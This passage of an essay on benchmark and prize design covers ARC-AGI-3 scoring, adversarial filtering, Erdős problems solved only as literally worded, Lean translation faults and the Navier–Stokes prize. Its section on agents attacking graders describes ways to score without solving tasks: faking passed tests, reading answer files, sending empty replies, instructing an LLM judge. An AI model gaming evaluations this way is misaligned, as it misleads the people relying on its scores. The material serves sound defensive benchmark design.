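The designers also published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that humans had made. A perfect public score therefore doesn't show that a program can solve the games itself, and the official leaderboard doesn't report public scores. Public scores can also mislead honest entrants. According to ARC Prize (2026), one prizewinner in the 2026 contest found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly.

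Before accepting a game, the designers tested it with a trivial solver that pressed buttons at random. Levels after the first had to remain unbeaten through a million random moves. The designers also mapped the states a player could reach to estimate how often random play would win, and set a limit of one win in 10,000 attempts. They were less strict about first levels, which act as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

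The designers checked that the games differed by asking whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test uses description length to measure novelty, whereas a size limit uses it to exclude lookup tables.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each completed level it is

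(human actions / AI actions)²,

where the human figure comes from one of the better performers among the ten people who tried the game. The ratio can't exceed 1.15, so that an AI system which finds a two-move exploit doesn't get an enormous score for one level. For a level that took the human 10 actions:

| Actions the AI system takes | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
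| 100 | 1% |

The game ends once the system has used five times as many actions as a typical human. Stopping there saves money, and the system loses at most about 4% of the level's score. Later levels also count for more than early ones, which a player is more likely to beat by luck.

Blind search is unlikely to succeed under these rules. If a level needs 20 moves with four choices at each, there are about a trillion possible sequences, and the system may take only about 100 actions. But the score counts only actions in the game, so a system that works out the rules can build its own copy of the game and search it between moves for as long as it likes.

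The strongest systems build something like a model of the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Frieder's agents tested guesses with short runs of actions and saved the confirmed rules in files. The designers wanted systems to model the games and plan ahead, so searching inside such a model is hardly a trivial solution. The action count therefore seems to rule out blind search while allowing planned search.

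### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness let the model keep only the notes it chose to write, while the other also preserved its internal reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

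| System | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The two September runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, or about $475 and $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set. Higher reasoning effort also made the standard run cheaper, because the model needed fewer moves. At medium effort, that run cost about $48,000 and scored only 38.6%.

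OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving reasoning and condensing the history tripled an earlier model's score. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on the same terms. Both positions are reasonable, but the two setups measure different things, so a problem statement should specify what a solver may remember.

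A harness can also contain the solution. The designers hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another. Preserving a model's own reasoning gives it no information about any particular game, so it seems much less like a shortcut.

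ARC-AGI-3's offline contest, in which entrants must run everything on limited hardware, was harder. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and nobody has claimed the $700,000 grand prize. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. A model came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its release, so anyone who relies on a benchmark being difficult will probably have to keep replacing it.

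### Adversarial filtering

ARC-AGI-2's designers removed tasks that earlier programs had solved. Researchers who build language benchmarks have automated this process, called adversarial filtering, because models were using clues that question writers had left by accident.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues described a well-known benchmark shortcut in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). In the test they studied, a model is given two sentences and must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence was right about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Words such as "nobody" were more common in second sentences that contradicted the first, so the classifier often didn't need the first sentence.

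*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), an early benchmark built with adversarial filtering, tests whether a model can predict what happens next in a described scene. Each question has one real ending and three false ones written by a language model. Zellers and colleagues repeatedly trained classifiers to spot the false endings and replaced any that were too easy to spot.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) drops whole questions instead. Its questions ask which of two things a sentence refers to, and the filter works like this:

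1. Convert each question into a list of numbers, using an existing language model.
2. Train a simple classifier on a random portion of the questions and test it on the others. Do this 64 times with different portions.
3. For each question, calculate how often the classifiers answered it correctly when they had not trained on it.
4. Drop up to 500 of the questions with the highest rates, provided the rate is at least 75%.
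5. Start again with the remaining questions, and stop when fewer than 500 qualify for removal.

The classifiers are tested on questions they weren't trained on, so they succeed only if a question shares a pattern with others. The procedure repeats because removing one pattern can leave another as the easiest clue. It reduced about 44,000 questions to about 12,000. The best model then scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people and 50% for guessing.

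A filter removes only the clues that its own model can detect. When Zellers and colleagues released *SWAG*, the best model scored below 60% and people scored 88%. Within months, Google's BERT model reached about 86%. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues showed that BERT could get about 75% without seeing the start of the scene, so it was mostly relying on differences between real and generated endings. They built a new test with BERT as the filter, and BERT's score fell below 50%.

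That drop illustrates the main objection to adversarial filtering, that it ties a test to the weaknesses of one model. Suppose models A and B each solve 70 questions out of 100, including 50 that both solve. If the designer removes everything A solves, 30 questions remain. A now scores zero and B scores 67%, though both scored 70% on the original test.

Phang, Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered tests with 18 different models and found that stronger filters produced harder tests, but the ranking of the evaluated models could change a lot depending on which model was the filter. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. A question with a wrong answer key is an extreme case, since a good model's correct answer will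 be marked wrong and the filter will never remove the question.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that models trained on filtered data did better on unfamiliar kinds of test. This partly answers the objection that filtering only removes whatever one model happens to know. Removing only that shouldn't help models on other tests, so the improvement suggests that the filter had removed misleading patterns.

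The reply is most convincing when the filter is far weaker than the systems being compared and works differently from them. A designer can also use several filters, have people check every remaining question, and publish scores on the unfiltered test. ARC-AGI-2 does well by this standard, because its filter was a set of search programs from 2020 and people solved every task that remained. Filtering a test with today's best model and then ranking that model's competitors on it is much harder to defend.

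### An agent that does nothing

Weak tests are even easier to find among benchmarks for AI agents, which act in an environment instead of answering questions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. On the airline section of one, τ-bench, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

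In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service worker who can change bookings in a database. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. Some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, and the agent should refuse. A proper refusal leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing. An empty agent, which never does anything, passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%).

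Like the inert agents that satisfy a safety condition, this agent shows that the test needs a second requirement, such as a check that the agent told the customer why it refused. Removing the refusal tasks would also lower the empty agent's score, but the benchmark would no longer catch agents that break the airline's rules.

Zhu and colleagues divide the faults into invalid tasks and invalid graders. A task is invalid if an agent can pass it without the skill it is supposed to test, or can't pass it even with that skill. A grader is invalid if it accepts failures or rejects successes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could score 100% without doing any of the jobs because the benchmark didn't fully isolate its tests from the agents. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, the tests sometimes missed faulty repairs. Such faults could make a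 score wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

Their checklist asks designers to

- run a do-nothing agent and report its score;
- show that each task is solvable, ideally with a working solution;
- keep the answers and the grading code out of the agent's reach;
- test the grader on wrong answers as well as right ones;
- publish known faults and the statistical uncertainty of the scores.

They applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability with complicated grading, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

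### Agents that attack the grader

A do-nothing agent can't reveal benchmark faults that take some effort to exploit. In 2026 Wang, Mang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that looks for such faults automatically. *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks* reports that the agent examined eight prominent benchmarks and found ways to score highly on all of them, in most cases close to 100%, without solving the tasks.

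| Benchmark | What the agent did | Why it worked |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | added a ten-line file that marked every test as passed | the tests ran where the agent could change files |
| WebArena | opened a file on the same computer that contained the answers | the browser could read local files |
| FieldWorkArena | sent an empty reply | the grader checked only that a reply had arrived |

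The do-nothing check would have caught only the third fault. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend also trying an agent that acts at random, one that tampers with the grader's files, and one that writes instructions to any language model used as a judge. They also advise running the grader on a separate machine, after the agent has finished.

These attacks prove that high scores were possible without any work, but not how many published scores depended on such faults. Finding that out would require reading records of what the agents did. A benchmark that survives automated attacks may also still have a fault that a more capable agent will find. Rerunning the attacks whenever a stronger model appears would take little work compared with evaluating that model on the benchmark.

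## Problems solved as written but not as intended

Automated attacks can reveal faults in a benchmark's grader, but they can't show whether the benchmark tests what its designers intended. Mathematics has the best counts of how often a correct answer solves the problem as written but not as intended, because AI systems have now tried hundreds of open problems at a time.

### Counts from the Erdős problems

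The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on the website erdosproblems.com. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems still marked open to an AI agent in December 2025. The agent checked its own work and put forward 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

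| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) solved the problem as written but not as intended. Of the other 13, five cited published solutions, four rediscovered known ones, and four seemed to be new, though two of those solved only part of a problem.

The 79% probably overstates how badly the problems were worded. Most of the misreadings arose because some technical terms have several standard meanings and nobody had told the agent which ones the website uses. A misread problem is also often much easier than the intended one, so misreadings will be overrepresented among the problems an AI system can solve. The 50 answers come from only 7% of the problems tried. But someone who judges submissions mostly sees problems that solvers think they have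 solved, so the rate they see may be closer to 79%.

Sometimes the poser made the mistake. Problem 75 asks for an infinite network in which giving linked points different colours takes ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity). Every large finite piece must also contain many points with no links between them. Erdős meant the network to have only ℵ₁ points, but he left out this condition in one of his papers, and the website copied that version. The agent found a correct and non-trivial answer to the faulty version. Feng and colleagues learned of the error only when they consulted outside experts, although two other papers by Erdős state the problem correctly.

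This difficulty remains even when a computer checks the proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that another Google DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count these as nine statements from seven problems, and say that only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. One of the others, problem 741, uses the word "density", which could have at least three meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the third version is still open.

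### How problem 728 was tightened

Problem 728 asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. A gap of 1 is easy to get. For example, n = 10, a = 6 and b = 5 work, because 10! is 42 times 6! × 5!. The harder question is whether the gap can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n when a and b are both at least some fixed fraction ε of n.

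Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page with a Lean translation of the problem, notes that the website's version was trivial because it didn't keep the gap, a + b − n, close to log n. The problem asks for a! × b! to divide n! × (a + b − n)!. A solver could set a = n, which makes the gap equal to b and both products equal to n! × b!. With n = 100 and b = 50, the gap is 50, while log n is about 4.6.

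One repair is to limit the gap from above as well, so that it lies between C log n and C′ log n for any chosen C < C′. This works only if ε is fixed first and a solution is then required for every C and C′, as in the Lean translation. With ε = 0.1, C = 1 and C′ = 2, the trick of setting a = n still succeeds at n = 10 and b = 3, because the gap of 3 lies between 2.3 and 4.6. With the same ε, it fails for C = 0.001 and C′ = 0.002, because n would have to exceed 10²¹⁷ to allow a gap of even 1, and b would then be far too small a fraction of n. If the solver could choose ε after seeing C and C′, the trick would always work.

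Another repair is to require a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, which rules out a = n directly. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) presents a proof that, for infinitely many n, there are solutions meeting this condition and both limits on the gap.

Sothanaphan also records how people decided the problem was solved. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by the AI system Aristotle, based on an argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Readers of the website's forum agreed that the proof settled one version of a vague problem and called it a partial result. By the next day they had identified the version they thought Erdős meant, and Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version. Aristotle produced the new proof on 6 January. The restatement delayed these AI systems by two days, but it could have wasted months of a human solver's time.

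Erdős died in 1996, so nobody could ask him whether the readers were right. Google DeepMind says only that the result appears to answer the question "in the spirit it was intended". The readers' choice seems sensible because their version excludes the trivial answer and still leaves something to prove.

### Errors in translating a problem into Lean

Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone first has to translate the problem into that statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Its contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements, which they sort by where the fault arose:

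- In a translation error, the original wording is clear but the Lean version says something else.
- In an underspecified problem, the original is right but leaves out details that readers would supply for themselves.
- In a source error, the original wording is not what its author meant.

At least 83% of the corrected faults were translation errors. Subtraction can easily cause one, because Lean returns zero when subtracting one natural number from another would give a negative result. It evaluates 1 + 1 − 5 as 0, for example. A careless translation of problem 728 might therefore allow a = 1, b = 1 and n = 5, since 0! is 1 and 1! × 1! divides every integer. The actual translation excludes this case by requiring a + b to be larger than n.

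Problem 978 was missing conditions. It originally asked whether a polynomial f of degree k has "(k−2)-power-free" values f(n) for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides f(n). For k = 3, this would mean that no prime divides f(n), so f(n) could only be 1 or −1, which happens for only finitely many n. The answer is also trivially no if some prime raised to the power k − 2 divides every value of f. After several attempts at a translation, the problem gained the conditions that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no such prime exists.

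A problem's original wording and its formal version can both be faulty. In November 2025 Aristotle proved the Lean version of problem 124. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was correct. The Lean version contained an unintended extra assumption, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that the proof never used it. The more serious fault was in the original wording, which made the problem much easier than its posers intended. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle, agreed that the intended problem was still open.

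Contributors to the collection look for faults by writing small test statements whose answers they already know. These tests, together with basic facts about new definitions, make up 36% of the collection. Contributors also run automated provers on the open conjectures. When a prover succeeds, it is usually because the statement was wrong, so they inspect the proof before treating the conjecture as solved. Anyone who poses a formal problem can run the same checks before publishing it, just as benchmark designers can test a benchmark with an agent that does nothing.

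A solver could also redefine a word that a conjecture uses, so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, and then prove it. To prevent this in their benchmark of 68 open conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker that requires the statement and every definition it depends on to be identical to a trusted copy. This ensures that the solver proved the official statement, but doesn't show that the official statement matches the problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that the 18 statements in the benchmark that AI translated may contain errors.

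### Formal statements and scores in alignment

Alignment problems are even harder to translate, because words such as "oversight" and "correction" have no agreed mathematical definitions. In 2026 a researcher used AI to help write a Lean model of the field's open problems, reducing each to a true-or-false proposition. One was corrigibility, or how to build AI systems that let people correct them. The researcher illustrated it with debate, a proposed supervision method in which two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner.

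A reader who examined the code found that one theorem was a trivial inequality between whole numbers, with names taken from debate. Its title suggested that debate could find the truth even when something interfered with the judge's ability to make corrections. The researcher agreed that the title was misleading, because the theorem wasn't about the debate game. Another theorem was supposed to show that a single error by the judge could certify a false claim. The reader objected that its proof only gave one example of a wrong judge reaching a wrong verdict. The researcher correctly replied that one example is enough to refute the claim that debate always certifies the truth, but this tells us very little about debate.

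The reader also noticed that the code often used the keyword "axiom", which tells Lean to accept a statement without proof. One axiom was that if the channel for correcting a system has integrity, the system preserves the process of correction. The researcher explained that these axioms were hypotheses for others to check. That is a reasonable way to map a field's assumptions, but a successful run in Lean isn't evidence for them. A useful test is to replace every suggestive name with a letter and see whether the theorem is still interesting.

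A numerical score can also fail to measure progress on the intended problem. In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The usual score is the share of the accuracy gap that a method recovers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

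A solver can raise this score without learning anything about weak supervision. On mathematics questions, it could ignore the weak labels and train the strong model on that model's own most common answers. If the task is to judge whether a program works, it could run the program. Both methods may be useful, but neither helps when nobody can check an answer and the strong model may be wrong or dishonest. A poser can test for these shortcuts by scrambling the weak labels and rerunning the method. If the score barely falls, the method wasn't learning from the labels. Keeping the correct answers on a separate machine prevents the solver from copying them.

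### The Navier–Stokes prize

The dispute over wording with the largest prize at stake concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether smooth solutions can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. The official problem statement, written by Charles Fefferman in 2000, lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them is enough. For A or B, the solver must prove that solutions never break down when no external force acts on the fluid. For C or D, the solver must prove that breakdown can happen, and may add a smooth external force.

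In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof of breakdown in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The proof uses a specially designed force to establish statements C and D of the official problem. Its Lean version uses the statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical changes, so the translation into Lean is not in dispute.

Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts care about fluids without an external force. On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that the breakdown in OpenAI's solution disappears if the force is removed. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem unsolved. Diego Córdoba, whose earlier work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa laid out the method for building such forces, defends including them,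 arguing that every known fluid is subject to some external force.

In the official statement, A concerns fluids without a force and C allows one, so both can be true. Proving C therefore leaves A open. If C had also required the force to be zero, it would have been the exact negation of A, and settling one would have settled the other. A poser who offers a prize for an answer in either direction should check that the two answers contradict each other.

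The periodic alternatives, B and D, in which the fluid repeats in endless copies of one box, also have a problem if only the velocity has to repeat. The pressure can then fall steadily from box to box and push all the fluid in one direction. A fluid that starts at rest with no external force could stay still or start moving, and both would count as solutions. This would also make D harder to prove, since the push might carry the fluid away from the places where a force designed to make the solution break down would act. The statement therefore needs to require the pressure to repeat as well.

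### Clay's rules

Even when a solution meets a problem's wording, Clay requires further review before paying the prize. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026), the solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, and at least two years must pass while mathematicians check it and broadly accept it. A committee of experts then examines it. Under these rules, OpenAI's proof can't win before late 2028. The guide's Japanese edition, 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題とは？* (2026), reports that Clay has said the Navier–Stokes problem seems to be settled, but had not decided on a prize as of November.

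Clay can also recognize earlier work on which a solution crucially depends and recommend including its author in the award, according to a rule quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user. That could matter for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose method OpenAI's proof completed.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has a separate rule for counterexamples to most of its prize problems. If a counterexample effectively resolves the problem, Clay may award the full prize. If the problem survives with new wording or without a special case, Clay may award a small prize, paid from other funds so that the million dollars remains available. The rule doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes or P versus NP, where Clay will consider the full prize for an answer in either direction.

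Erdős's first problem is not a Clay problem, but it shows how hard it can be to decide whether a solution deserves a full prize. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like. Mathematicians already knew that the largest number must be at least about 2ⁿ/√n, but nobody knows how close to that it can get, so a natural rewording of the question is still open. Even so, a judge could reasonably argue for a full prize because Erdős asked a definite question and the disproof answers it.

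### Three policies for unintended solutions

A poser can pay for the literal solution and restate the problem, let judges decide, or publish the intent as a binding condition.

| Policy | Cost to solvers | Cost to the poser |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and restate | people working on the intended problem may lose the prize to a loophole | a full prize for each loophole |
| Let judges decide | a correct solution may earn nothing | time spent judging, and disputes |
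| Make the intent binding | they must predict how others will read it | defining the intent, which may have loopholes of its own |

Paying for the literal solution is the fairest policy for solvers who relied on the wording. It works well when prizes are small and the loophole is useful to know about. But if a poser offers $10,000 and three solvers in turn find three different loopholes, the poser pays $30,000 and gets only a better problem statement. AI systems make this more likely, because they can search a long list of problems for faulty ones at a few hundred dollars each.

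Judges protect the poser from this, and they can also reward work that the wording excludes. For example, Adamczewski and Bloom accept only a proof or disproof, so a solver gets no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, even though mathematicians might consider that a satisfactory resolution. Judges can be necessary even when a computer can check the answer. The benchmark HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches a known value to many digits, so it also needs an AI judge to reject entries that simply contain the digits.

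The disadvantage is that solvers can't be sure they will be paid. A solver who expects a 40% chance of rejection should value a $10,000 prize at no more than $6,000, and may work on another problem instead. ARC accepted this drawback in its 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge and in the discretionary prize in its 2026 contest.

A binding statement of intent works best when the poser can make it precise. For problem 75, it would have been enough to say that the network must have only ℵ₁ points, and for Navier–Stokes, that breakdown must happen without an external force. Someone has to interpret a vaguer condition, such as "the solution must bring understanding", so in practice the judges decide anyway. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Equation* gives understanding as a reason for wanting a proof, but people could argue indefinitely about whether OpenAI's proof provides enough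 of it. But a narrow statement of intent can also exclude an unexpected solution that the poser would have welcomed.

For most alignment problems, it is probably best for the poser to make the precise parts of the intent binding, publish examples of answers that would not count, and let judges handle the rest. If an answer meets the wording through a loophole, the poser could pay the solver a smaller sum announced in advance, as in Clay's rule for counterexamples, and keep the main prize open for the restated problem. This rewards the solver for a correct answer without making the poser pay the full prize for each mistake in the wording.

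Solvers should also be able to submit a short outline and get a ruling before doing most of the work. The forum's readers did something close to this when they told Barreto which version of problem 728 they would accept.
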